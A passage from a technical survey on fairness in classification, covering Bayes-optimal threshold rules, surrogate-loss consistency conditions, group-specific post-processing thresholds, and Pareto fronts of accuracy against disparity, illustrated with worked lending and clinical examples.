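The rule also shows where fairness reduces accuracy. Refusing someone with a 55% chance of repaying raises the probability of an error by 0.10, while refusing someone with a 95% chance raises it by 0.90. A small λ changes only the decisions about people whose chance of repaying is near 50%. Menon and Williamson conclude that the loss of accuracy depends on how closely the probability of repayment aligns with the probability of group membership. If the features that predict repayment are poor predictors of group membership, a fairness requirement reduces accuracy only slightly.

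One can apply the rule without a fairness surrogate by training one model to estimate η and another to estimate g, then combining them. Changing λ then requires no retraining. Menon and Williamson tried this with two logistic regressions on the German credit data, using age above 25 as the sensitive attribute. The results were generally competitive with those of the covariance method, and the average of the two error rates was lower at high levels of fairness. But the approach needs good estimates of both probabilities, because an error in either moves an applicant's threshold or their position relative to it.

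### Three conditions on the slopes at zero

Surrogate training minimises the average of an accuracy surrogate L minus λ times a fairness surrogate F, without estimating g. F is subtracted because it measures how badly the score predicts group membership, and a fair score should predict group membership badly.

Let L₊(t) and L₋(t) be the accuracy loss at score t for people with a positive and a negative label, and let F_a(t) and F_b(t) be the fairness term for the two groups. Song and colleagues prove that three conditions on the slopes at a score of zero determine whether the minimum gives the best decisions. For demographic parity, with both kinds of error costing the same, they are:

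1. L₊′(0) < L₋′(0). Raising the score from zero must do more good, or less harm, for someone with a positive label than for someone with a negative one.
2. L₊′(0) − L₋′(0) = F_a′(0) − F_b′(0). The accuracy and fairness surrogates must have the same difference in slopes.
3. ½L₊′(0) + ½L₋′(0) = λ[pF_a′(0) + (1 − p)F_b′(0)]. The objective must be flat at zero for someone with an even chance of a positive label and an average chance of belonging to group a.

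The theorem also requires the combined objective to be strictly convex for every person and bounded below. A convex function has its minimum to the right of zero exactly when its slope at zero is negative, so this one slope settles the decision. Using the third condition, the slope for a person with probabilities η and g simplifies to

(η − ½)(L₊′(0) − L₋′(0)) − λ(g − p)(F_a′(0) − F_b′(0)).

If the two differences in slope are the same negative number, that number factors out and leaves η − ½ − λ(g − p) in the brackets. The slope is then negative exactly when the best rule approves.

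The first and third conditions reduce to those for ordinary classification when λ is zero. The second, which has no counterpart in ordinary classification, fixes the weight of fairness relative to accuracy, which the two surrogates could otherwise distort. Halving the fairness term, for example, would make training at λ = 0.3 produce the best decisions for λ = 0.15.

This kind of mismatch does little harm to someone who tries many values of λ and counts the decisions each time, because the same decisions appear at a different λ. It matters when the bank has fixed λ in advance or a researcher compares two methods at the same λ.

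The logistic loss with the linear fairness term meets all three conditions. The slopes of the logistic loss at zero are −½ for a positive label and ½ for a negative one, a difference of −1. The fairness term is −(1 − p)t in group a and pt in group b, so its slopes also differ by −1. Both sides of the third condition are zero for any λ. Song and colleagues show that versions of the hinge and exponential losses also work with a linear fairness term, and give similar conditions for equal opportunity.

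The conditions guarantee the right decisions for every pair of probabilities in the permitted range, but a particular population can still get the right decisions when the conditions fail. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the loss is t² for positive labels and (t − 1)² for negative ones, so people more likely to have a positive label get lower scores. The population has two kinds of people, with adjusted values of 0.6 and 0.7. Both should get a positive decision, and both do, because their scores happen to be 0.4 and 0.3.

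### One applicant at different weights

Take an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying and an 80% chance of belonging to group a, which makes up half of all applicants. With the logistic loss and the linear term, the objective for such applicants is

log(1 + e^t) − St,

where S is the adjusted value, 0.55 − 0.3λ. The minimum is at the score whose sigmoid equals S, so the trained model's predicted probability is the adjusted value.

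| λ | Threshold for η | Adjusted value | Best score | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Approve |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.08 | Approve |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.46 | −0.16 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −1.10 | Refuse |
| 2 | 1.10 | −0.05 | None | Refuse |

At λ = 0.3 the decision turns negative, as the best rule requires. At λ = 2 the surrogate objective becomes log(1 + e^t) + 0.05t, where t is the score. Its value is about −0.5 at a score of −10 and −5 at a score of −100. Lowering the score always reduces the objective, so it has no minimum. The original problem still has a clear answer at λ = 2, which is to refuse.

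### From surrogate risk to true risk

Training on real data stops short of the exact minimum, so it is useful to know how much a small shortfall matters. Let E be the amount by which a model's true weighted sum exceeds the best possible value, and let E_s be the same excess for the surrogate objective. For the logistic loss with the linear term, Song and colleagues prove that

E ≤ min{½, √(E_s/2)}.

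The bound comes from comparing how much a wrong decision about one person adds to the true sum and to the surrogate. If the person's adjusted value is S, the wrong decision adds |S − ½| to the true sum. It adds at least 2(S − ½)² to the surrogate, because a score of zero gives the lowest surrogate on the wrong side. For the applicant above at λ = 0.3, approval adds 0.04 to the true sum and at least 0.0032 to the surrogate. Averaging over everyone gives the square root in the bound.

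The square root makes the guarantee improve slowly. A surrogate excess of 0.02 guarantees a true excess of at most 0.10, and guaranteeing at most 0.01 requires a surrogate excess of 0.0002. The hinge loss has a better bound for equal opportunity when all the costs are equal, because the true excess then never exceeds the surrogate excess.

Even a small true excess allows a large disparity D. With equal groups and λ = 0.3, D has a weight of only 0.075, so an excess of 0.01 could come from an error rate two percentage points above the best one, or from an unchanged error rate with D about 13 points higher.

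This bound, like the one for ordinary classification, compares a model with the best of all possible functions, so it may stay loose for a linear score.

### The upper limit on λ

For the logistic loss with the linear term, everyone's adjusted value must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The highest permitted λ is therefore the smallest value of

- η/(g − p) among people with g above p, and
- (1 − η)/(p − g) among people with g below p.

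The applicant above sets a limit of 0.55/0.3, or about 1.83. Someone with the same g but only a 5% chance of repaying sets a limit of 0.17. So the limit tends to come from people whose decisions are not in doubt. The bank would refuse the second person anyway, so pushing their score towards minus infinity lowers the covariance without changing a decision.

This is the degeneracy that Bendekgey and Sudderth found. In the earlier example of an occupation that employs 5% of group a and 3% of group b, a quarter of its workers have a positive label and 62.5% belong to group a. With groups of equal size, the formula gives a limit of 0.25/0.125 = 2 on the weight of the covariance. The covariance is a quarter of the difference between the mean scores, so this limit is equivalent to the critical weight of 0.5 on that difference.

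Song and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with two features. They drew the features from bell-shaped distributions and kept only people for whom both features were between −6 and 6. This gave a limit of 1.18. Without the cutoff, some people's chances of a positive label would be arbitrarily close to zero, and the limit would fall to zero. They set the target weight to 0.6, trained on samples of 20,000 and repeated each setting 20 times.

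The excess true risk was lowest when training used the target weight of 0.6, as expected, since training with another weight optimises a different objective. The excess risk remained small for other weights below 1.18 and rose steeply above that. The simulation was easier than real training because the model's two inputs were the true values of η and g. The best decision boundary is a straight line in those two quantities, so a linear score could reproduce it.

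A second simulation used the exponential loss, which removes the limit. The logistic loss eventually grows linearly, so a strong enough linear penalty can always outweigh it, but the exponential loss grows faster than any linear penalty. For the applicant above at λ = 2, half the exponential loss with the same fairness term has its minimum at a score of about −0.92. However, the exponential loss is more sensitive to wrong labels. At a margin of −5, it is about 148, while the logistic loss is about 5.

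The fairness penalty can also go into the weights on errors. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), which extends the threshold rule to several sensitive attributes, weights a wrong approval by the person's threshold and a wrong refusal by 1 minus that threshold. At λ = 0.3, the weights for the applicant above are 0.59 and 0.41. If a weighted logistic loss replaces the count of errors, the objective stays bounded as long as neither weight is negative. With two equally large groups, neither weight is negative for any λ up to 1, even for people almost certain to default. The bank has to estimate g for each person to set the weights.

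### Credit defaults

Song and colleagues also applied their method to 150,000 consumer credit records from the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The task was to predict which borrowers would have a serious delinquency (a payment at least 90 days late) within two years, and 6.7% of them did. The sensitive attribute was whether the borrower was under 25, and the classifiers did not see age when making decisions.

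A support vector machine (SVM) trained to weight both kinds of error equally flagged none of the delinquent borrowers. Song and colleagues therefore weighted a missed default four times as heavily as a false alarm. The model then caught 36% of the defaulters, with an equal opportunity gap of 0.127 between the age groups.

As λ increased, the gap fell to almost zero and then grew again. At λ = 0.9 the gap was 0.0015, and the average cost of errors was 0.0399, compared with 0.0401 without a penalty. At λ = 2 the gap was 0.489. Like SearchFair's penalty, this one applies to the signed difference, so a large weight reverses which group has the advantage.

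Logistic regression followed the same pattern, but the gap closed at λ = 0.4. If both surrogates had produced the best decisions for each λ, the gap would have closed at the same λ for both. A mismatch in the second condition could explain much of the difference. A logistic loss with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a slope difference of −½ at zero. Pairing it with a linear term whose slope difference is −1 would make λ = 0.4 act like 0.8.

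Song and colleagues link the sharp rise in cost and disparity above λ = 1.1 to passing the upper limit, but their formula suggests that the limit is lower. At λ = 0.9, someone with an even chance of defaulting is already over the limit if more than about 3.6% of defaulters with the same features are under 25. Among all defaulters, 2.2% are under 25, so the data probably includes people over the limit. The good result at λ = 0.9 is evidence that the method can work in practice, but the theorem may not cover that result.

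The measured gap is also imprecise, because only about 220 defaulters in the data were under 25. The share of them that the model catches therefore has a standard error of around three percentage points, so a gap of 0.0015 on these records is compatible with a gap of several percentage points among new borrowers.

A positive decision here means flagging someone as a likely defaulter. The penalty closed the gap by raising the scores of people who resembled younger defaulters, so the original model must have flagged a smaller share of younger defaulters (about 24%) than of older ones (37%). Equalising these rates means flagging more young people. If a lender refuses loans to the people it flags, the gap in flagging rates between younger and older people who would repay matters at least as much, but the study does not report it.

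### Why a linear constraint can still fail

The theorem is compatible with the failures of the linear constraint. With unlimited data and any function allowed, minimising the logistic loss under a covariance limit is a convex problem. Its solution normally also minimises the loss plus λ times the covariance for some λ, so the theorem can apply to it. But λ is set by the need to bring the covariance to the limit, and it may be far too small to change any decisions.

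The eight applicants from earlier sections show this. Suppose each of them stands for a large number of people, and the bank sees the sensitive attribute. With λ = 0.05, these chances of repaying produce exactly the scores used before:

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Adjusted value | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of group a | 0.756 | 0.731 | 1 | Approve |
| One quarter of group a | 0.072 | 0.047 | −3 | Refuse |
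| Three quarters of group b | 0.244 | 0.269 | −1 | Refuse |
| One quarter of group b | 0.928 | 0.953 | 3 | Approve |

Without a penalty, the mean scores would be 0.21 in group a and −0.21 in group b. A penalty weight of 0.05 makes both means zero, so the model meets the strictest covariance limit. The model also makes the best possible decisions for that weight, which is too small to justify refusing anyone with a 76% chance of repaying. The demographic parity gap is 0.50 with or without the penalty.

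Increasing the weight λ does not solve the problem. The best rule's decisions do not change until λ reaches 0.51, but the surrogate objective has no minimum once λ exceeds 0.14. Even with the true measure, the bank would go straight from a gap of 0.50 to refusing all of group a and approving all of group b. Parity lies between these two policies, and reaching it requires either choosing between them at random or using a different objective.

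This may also explain why Lohaus and colleagues found that the constraint failed most clearly in flexible models. A small weight may be enough to remove the covariance in such models, and it changes few decisions. A linear model may need a larger weight, which can leave a smaller gap even though the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

The bank can find D by counting a model's decisions. Suppose it trains with several weights and finds that D is 0.05 at one of them. If that model minimises the true weighted sum, no model with D at or below 0.05 can have a lower error rate, because its sum would then be lower. If the weight stays below the limit, the result of Song and colleagues could also give SearchFair the accuracy guarantee it lacks, for a sufficiently flexible model with enough data.

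### Guarantees for a chosen limit

*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives the most accurate decisions possible under a limit of δ on the demographic parity gap. If the most accurate classifier overall already meets this limit, it remains the best choice. In practice, a limit can have no effect over a wide range of values. In experiments in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, the required ratio between the groups' approval rates began to affect training at about 0.3 to 0.4 on the Adult data and 0.7 to 0.8 on the law school data.

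Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee of this kind for a surrogate in *SLIDE*. They call a trained model fairness-consistent if the probability that its true gap exceeds the chosen limit by any fixed margin goes to zero as the sample grows. They argue that a model trained with a hinge surrogate need not be fairness-consistent, because more data does not make the hinge constraint equivalent to the original one.

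Their surrogate is a ramp that is 0 for scores up to 0, rises linearly to 1 at a score of τ, and stays at 1 for higher scores. They prove that training under this constraint produces fairness-consistent models whose loss approaches that of the best fair model.

Kim and colleagues compared the hinge and ramp surrogates on a toy problem with a linear model and a measure of individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people. For each permitted level of unfairness, they chose the limit on each surrogate that best reproduced the set of truly fair models. The hinge's set moved further from the true set as the permitted unfairness increased, while the ramp's set stayed close.

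The proof concerns the exact minimum of a nonconvex problem, and training may not find that minimum. However, Kim and colleagues report that ordinary gradient methods worked well in their experiments. With τ = 0.25, the ramp gives the correct gap of 0.50 for the eight applicants, but it has no slope at any of their scores, much like a very steep sigmoid.

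## Adjusting the thresholds of one accurate model

A classifier can also meet a fairness limit without any fairness term in training. Post-processing keeps a trained model's scores and gives each group its own threshold. It needs no fairness surrogate, because it can compare thresholds by counting the decisions each would produce. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, most of them with a fairness method. On every dataset, the most accurate model, with its thresholds adjusted, matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity. However, the method requires each person's group membership at decision time, and the evidence comes from tabular data.

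### A front from eight probabilities

Suppose a bank knows how likely each of eight new applicants is to repay. The probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 in group a, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.8 in group b. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the bank approves three people in group a and one in group b. Approving someone with probability p is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing them is a mistake with probability p. The expected error is therefore

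(0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.2) / 8 = 25.6%.

No other set of decisions has a lower expected error. To narrow the demographic parity gap with the least added error, the bank should change its decisions on the applicants whose probabilities are closest to 0.5. Approving the applicant in group b whose probability is 0.45 raises the chance of a mistake on that applicant from 0.45 to 0.55, which adds 1.25 percentage points to the overall error. Refusing the applicant in group a whose probability is 0.6 adds another 2.5 points.

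| Threshold in a | Threshold in b | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 25.6% |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 26.9% |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.17 | 29.4% |

These three rows make up the front for demographic parity, except for the points the bank could add by choosing randomly between them. Because the groups are equally large, the best thresholds lie equally far above and below 0.5, so the bank can trace the front by changing only that distance.

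Equalised odds requires different thresholds. In the last row, the approval rates are equal, but the bank approves 64% of the people in group a who would repay and 81% of those in group b.

### Why earlier comparisons misled

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed post-processing for equalised odds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers reported improvements on it. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted many of these comparisons.

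One mistake was to compare models at different levels of disparity. Researchers usually post-processed a model until the groups' error rates were exactly equal, while the new methods left some disparity. In the bank example, the post-processed model has an error of 29.4% with thresholds chosen for no gap, and 26.9% with thresholds chosen for a gap of 0.25. A new method with an error of 27.5% and a gap of 0.25 would look more accurate than post-processing if compared only with the 29.4% result, even though it is less accurate at the same gap.

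The other error was to compare methods that started from different models. If a new method uses a strong learning algorithm and the post-processed model comes from a weak one, the new method may outperform the post-processed model only because its scores are better.

Unprocessing deals with this second problem. It takes a model trained for fairness and sets each group's threshold to minimise error, with no fairness limit. Suppose a fairness method produces scores 0.11 below the true probabilities in group a and 0.11 above them in group b. With a common threshold of 0.5, the model approves two people in each group and has an error of 29.4%. Unprocessing could set the thresholds at 0.39 in group a and 0.61 in group b, which restores the original decisions, with their gap of 0.50 and error of 25.6%. The fairness training had shifted the scores without changing anyone's rank within their group,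 so the bank could still recover the most accurate decisions by changing the thresholds.

After unprocessing, researchers can compare all models by accuracy alone and then post-process the best one to any level of disparity. A model trained without a fairness term hardly changes under unprocessing, because its scores tend to be calibrated within each group. When scores are calibrated this way, about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have a positive label, so the most accurate threshold is the same for every group.

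To compare models at the same level of disparity, Cruz and Hardt also needed a way to post-process for a chosen limit on the equalised odds gap. At each threshold, the model approves some share of a group's negative cases and some share of its positive cases. Plotting one share against the other for all thresholds gives the group's ROC curve. Exact equalised odds requires every group to be at the same point on this plot, so all the groups must be able to reach that point. This can force all but one group below its own curve, where some decisions are random.

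A limit of 0.05 allows the groups' points to differ by up to 0.05 in each rate. In one example, this was enough to put every group's point back on that group's own curve, so no decision had to be random. Solving a linear programme gives the most accurate points within the limit, usually in a few seconds.

### Results on census and health data

Cruz and Hardt used the five American Community Survey tasks, with race as the sensitive attribute. They combined four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods, including two versions of the reductions approach. Counting the standard algorithms on their own, this made 20 types of model. For each task, they trained 50 models of each type with different settings, or 1,000 in total.

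The procedure for each dataset had four steps:

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess them on a validation set of 20% and pick the most accurate, ignoring fairness.
3. Use the same validation set to find thresholds for that model at each limit on the equalised odds gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with the original 1,000 models on the remaining 20%.

They repeated the experiment with only the two largest racial groups and on a health survey of 49,075 people, which brought the total to 11,000 models.

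In every case, adjusting the thresholds of the one chosen model gave a front that dominated or matched all the other models within 95% confidence intervals. The intervals came from bootstrapping, which draws many new test sets from the original one at random, with replacement, and recalculates the accuracy and the gap on each.

A finding that two methods "matched" is more precise when the test set is larger. With about 320,000 people, as in the income task, an accuracy of 80% has a confidence interval of roughly ±0.14 percentage points. With the 15,675 people in the health survey's test set, the interval would be about ±0.6 points, so a fairness method could be half a point better without the difference being detectable. The intervals for the gap are wider because the gap depends on the smallest groups.

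The design gave the competing methods one advantage. They were the best of 1,000 models on the test data, whereas the post-processed model had to be chosen before anyone saw that data. Some of the competitors probably looked good by luck, but they still did not beat the post-processed model.

All the winning models used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The winners on the income and health insurance tasks had no fairness method, but those on the other three tasks did. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may have an advantage because they use more computation. The slowest took ten to a hundred times as long to train as plain gradient boosting. Other research suggests that fairness constraints can help a model learn about small groups when some labels are wrong.

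The number of groups strongly affected the equalised odds gap. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. On the tasks about moving house and employment, the gap with two groups was below 0.01 before any adjustment, so the two-group versions of those tasks are of little use for comparing fairness methods.

### The sensitive attribute and the law

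Group-specific thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Some laws forbid this. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model counts as such a test, that provision rules out the thresholds in the bank example. The provision concerns employment, so it does not determine whether group-specific thresholds are legal in lending or medicine.

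A classifier trained for fairness without access to the group attribute may still make decisions similar to those produced by group-specific thresholds. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, examined the multi-gradient method of Liu and Vicente on the Adult data. They used a separate logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of a high income, then calculated what share of each group the multi-gradient classifier approved at each probability. At a demographic parity gap of 0.05, the classifier applied a lower threshold to one group than to the other, although the thresholds were blurred. It had presumably inferred group membership from other features.

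Wilms and Heitz ask whether such a classifier should count as discriminatory if explicit group thresholds do, and what this means for the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The similarity weakens the argument that a blind classifier is more acceptable because it treats people with the same prospects alike, though it doesn't make explicit thresholds lawful.

Cruz and Hardt's results don't show which method is best where the law forbids using the protected attribute in decisions. A classifier that can't use the attribute can infer a person's group only approximately, so it may not achieve the same trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Surrogate training remains one way to build such a classifier.

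### When the scores are not accurate enough

The quality of the scores limits how well post-processing can work. Suppose the bank's model can't distinguish the applicants in group b whose true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.45, and gives both a score of 0.325. At a threshold of 0.5 the bank refuses both, so its expected error is still 25.6%. But to close the gap, it has to approve one of them without knowing which is the better risk. The option that adds the least error is to pick one of the two at random and refuse the applicant in group a whose probability is 0.6. The expected error is then 32.5%, compared with 29.4% if the model could distinguish the two applicants.

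Choosing the most accurate model does not guarantee the best accuracy-fairness front, because two models can make the same decisions at a common threshold while one ranks the refused applicants much better. In counterexamples by Woodworth and others (2017), no thresholds on the most accurate model give the best fair classifier.

Cruz and Hardt reply that such cases did not occur in their data. When they compared pairs of models on the income task, the more accurate model also had the better front after adjustment. Hardt, Price and Srebro gave theoretical support for this by proving that post-processing is close to the best possible under equalised odds when the scores are close to the true probabilities. Gradient boosting on a million records probably produces scores that are close enough. Scores may be worse on smaller datasets, and Cruz and Hardt call for more work on when post-processing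 stops being optimal in practice.

### Image data and choosing the trade-off later

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tested post-processing on photographs as well as tabular data. They were interested in organisations that have to change the trade-off after deployment, for example because a regulator tightens its rules. If a model has adjustable thresholds, these organisations can change the trade-off without retraining it.

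Their own method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), also ends with group thresholds but takes them into account when training the scores. It starts from a result about how accuracy recovers when the bank relaxes exact parity. Each person with probability p whose decision changes back adds |2p − 1| to the expected number of correct decisions. In the bank example, reapproving the applicant with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.2, or 2.5% of the eight decisions. People close to the fairest threshold change first, and they usually add the most because that threshold is the furthest from 0.5.

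GFB therefore trains a network to move scores that lie between the usual and fairest thresholds towards the fairest one. The objective also includes the ordinary prediction loss, because recovering more accuracy is only an improvement if accuracy at exact parity does not fall. The network's final layers separately learn to predict the label as well as possible from the earlier layers' features. Training needs a smooth stand-in for the demographic parity gap to calculate how the fairest threshold moves, but the final thresholds come from counting decisions.

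The table compares GFB with plain post-processing and two methods that train a new model for each trade-off. EPO steers gradient steps towards a chosen balance of the two losses, and FairBiNN assigns some layers of a network to accuracy and others to fairness. Both use a sigmoid surrogate for the demographic parity gap. Each value is a hypervolume (higher is better) for accuracy and the gap measured on actual decisions, averaged over five runs.

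| Dataset | Thresholds only | GFB | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA photographs | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace photographs | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

Plain thresholds did well on Adult but were behind the best method by 0.09 on CelebA and 0.07 on UTKFace. The difference on COMPAS was similar, but the standard deviations there were up to 0.08, so it may be due to chance.

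These results weaken the case for applying the census findings to images. They are consistent with the theory, in which no rule satisfying demographic parity can be more accurate than group thresholds applied to the true probabilities. The networks' scores must have been too inaccurate, or the thresholds must not have carried over well to the test data. Sakata and Fukuchi used one network design per dataset, whereas Cruz and Hardt selected the most accurate of 1,000 varied models. A wider search for accurate image models might have narrowed the difference.

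Changing the trade-off on CelebA took about 0.05 seconds with either threshold method, compared with about 37 minutes to retrain FairBiNN and 76 minutes to retrain EPO. Initial training took 50 minutes for GFB and 30 minutes for plain post-processing.

GFB needs the sensitive attribute to make each decision, and it works only with two groups and a yes-or-no label. The theory also assumes that the true probabilities are spread continuously, without many people sharing exactly the same value. It covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and the matching measure for people with a negative label, but not equalised odds, the measure used in the census experiments.

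### When the best rule passes over the likeliest cases

All the rules so far approve the people above a threshold. Wilms and Heitz prove that the best rules sometimes do the reverse in some groups, approving the people below the threshold and refusing those above it. They assume that the true probabilities are known, that decisions can depend on the group, and that unfairness is a single number calculated from each group's average benefit. Under these assumptions, every rule on the front still has one threshold per group.

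For demographic parity, approving people above a threshold is always enough, because each approval counts as the same benefit. This result changes when a positive decision helps some people and harms others. Suppose a treatment has a benefit of 1 for someone with a disease and a harm of 1 for someone without it. Treating someone who has the disease with probability p then has an expected benefit of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 0.5.

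Wilms and Heitz simulated this case with two groups of equal size, whose average probabilities of disease were 0.45 and 0.625. The clinic gained 1 for each sick person it treated and lost 0.5 for each healthy one, so without a fairness aim it would treat everyone with a probability above one third. Unfairness was the difference between the groups' average benefits. For differences above 0.18, the best rules were to treat people in both groups if their probability was above a threshold. For smaller differences, it was best to treat people in the second group only if their probability was below a threshold.

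This is because the second group benefits more, and withholding treatment from its sickest members reduces its average benefit with the least loss to the clinic. Withholding treatment from someone with a probability of 0.9 removes an expected benefit of 0.80, and the clinic loses 0.85, or about 1.1 per unit of benefit removed. For someone with a probability of 0.55, it removes 0.10, and the clinic loses 0.325, or about 3.3 per unit.

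Few clinics would accept such a rule, although no other rule does better on the two objectives. The example shows that a fairness measure based on equal average benefit can reward making one group worse off. A designer could avoid this result by considering only rules that treat people above a threshold, but the resulting front would be worse on the stated objectives.

The theorem does not cover measures that combine two differences, so it does not apply to equalised odds.

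### Measuring how far a model falls short

The best front depends only on how the true probabilities are distributed in each group. In the bank example, the eight probabilities were enough to draw it, without the applicants' incomes or debts. Researchers who can estimate these distributions can judge any model against the best achievable result, not only against other models.

In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) developed an estimator of this tradeoff for demographic parity and equal opportunity. It uses each person's group and a soft label, the probability that the person's label is positive. If many annotators label each person, for example, the soft label can be the share who answer positively.

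For demographic parity, the method minimises the error plus λ times the signed gap D. If the groups are equally large, this puts the thresholds at 0.5 + λ in group a and 0.5 − λ in group b. Like SearchFair, the method uses bisection to find a λ that closes the gap. For the eight applicants, the search interval runs from 0 to 0.5. The first midpoint, 0.25, gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25. The bank then approves one person in group a and two in group b, so λ is too large. The next midpoint, 0.125, gives thresholds of 0.625 and 0.375, and the bank approves two people in each group. The error and gap at each step give a point on the curve.

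The guarantees assume exact soft labels that spread continuously between 0 and 1, without too many people concentrated around any one value. One part of the data sets the thresholds and a separate part measures the error and the gap. To estimate the error to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the second part needs at least

(18/ε²) log(6/δ)

people. For 95% confidence, that is about 34,000 people for an accuracy of five percentage points and about 860,000 for one point. The first part also has to be large enough, and its required size grows with λ². These are worst-case figures, and in the experiments the estimates varied less between runs than those of any competing method.

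Sharma and colleagues tested the estimator on three kinds of data:

- Simulated data with 100 features, for which they could calculate the soft labels exactly. They used 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.
- Images of animals and objects with about 50 human labels each. One division of the images, such as animals and artefacts, served as the label and another as the sensitive attribute.
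- The Adult data, with soft labels from a logistic regression.

On all three, the estimated front had a lower error at a given gap than the models from a reductions method, a threshold-adjustment method, and Fairret, which adds smooth fairness penalties to training. A fourth method sometimes gave lower values, but it calculates a different lower bound that classifiers may be unable to reach.

The simulated data provides the best evidence because its soft labels are correct. On Adult, the estimate depends on the logistic regression. If the regression gives people a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, the estimator counts an error of 0.1 for each approval instead of 0.3. An overconfident regression therefore makes the front look better than it is and every classifier look worse by comparison.

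With a reliable front, one can measure a surrogate-trained model's shortfall by counting its decisions. Suppose such a model has a gap of 0.25 and an error of 30.0% on the eight applicants. The lowest error at that gap is 26.9%, so the model's shortfall is 3.1 percentage points. The bank could also have eliminated the gap with an error of 29.4%, which is still lower than the model's.

Adjusting the model's thresholds shows where the shortfall comes from. If new thresholds on the same scores reduced the error by 2.0 points, to 28.0%, at the same gap, then those 2.0 points came from the decision thresholds set by training on the surrogate. The other 1.1 points came from the scores, and only a better model could recover them.

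Wilms and Heitz made such a comparison for the multi-gradient method on Adult. They trained a logistic regression without the sensitive attribute on 5,000 people, then tried 10,000 pairs of group thresholds on the other 40,222. The resulting front clearly dominated the multi-gradient front. Part of the advantage could come from using the attribute to set thresholds, but this can't explain the difference at the most accurate end, where both groups have the same best threshold. The multi-gradient model was less accurate there because it only approximated that threshold.

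They chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure the results, which makes their front look better than it is. The effect is probably small, because there are so many people and only two thresholds.

Such comparisons could matter in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether a company could have met its goals with less inequality. An estimated front can show that a better rule is possible in principle. But building that rule requires a model that predicts each person's probability well, and the front does not show that the company could have trained one. If the company is not allowed to use the sensitive attribute, it may also be unable to remove part of the shortfall.

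## Separate objectives for each group, and fronts drawn from faulty labels

A front of overall error against a fairness gap can include a model that is worse than another for one group and better for none. Suppose one model has an error rate of 0.10 in group a and 0.20 in group b, and a second has an error rate of 0.20 in both. The second model has a higher overall error, but its accuracy parity gap is 0 instead of 0.10, so neither model dominates the other. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, treat each group's error as a separate objective. The first model then dominates the second, because its error is lower in group a and equal in group b.

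### The best model for the worst-off group

Martinez and colleagues choose the model with the lowest error in the worst-off group, considering only models that no other model dominates on group errors. This restriction matters when models tie on worst-group error. In the example above, that error is 0.20 for both models, so it alone would not rule out the second.

With two groups, this choice is also the undominated model with the smallest gap, but with three groups the two criteria can lead to different models. For example, a model with errors of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30 has a lower worst error than one with 0.20, 0.21 and 0.32, but a larger gap.

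Training minimises a weighted sum of the groups' average losses, with positive weights that add to 1. No model can dominate the result, since a dominating model would have a lower sum. For every undominated model to minimise the sum for some choice of weights, the losses must be convex in the model's outputs, and averaging two models' outputs must give another model that training could produce. Large neural networks roughly meet the second condition.

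The algorithm, called APStar, searches for the right weights:

1. Train a model with the current weights and measure each group's loss.
2. Find the groups whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss so far.
3. Shift the weights towards those groups and train again.
4. Store the new model if its worst-group loss is the lowest yet, then return to step 2.

The shifts get smaller over time. With one setting of the algorithm, the weights move half of the way towards the struggling groups in the first shift, a third in the next and a quarter after that. An improvement can make the steps larger again. A run with two groups might begin like this:

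| Round | Weights (a, b) | Losses (a, b) | Lowest worst-group loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.18, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.26, 0.23 | 0.25 |

By round 3 the algorithm has moved too much weight away from group a, whose loss is now above 0.25. The next shift therefore moves the weights a quarter of the way back towards group a, to about 0.37 and 0.63. The finished model can make decisions without data on anyone's group.

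### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The main experiment used the MIMIC-III dataset, which contains clinical notes on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. A neural network predicted which patients would die, based on how often the 10,000 most common words appeared in their notes. Martinez and colleagues divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died. They included the outcome because an ordinary model did badly on patients who died.

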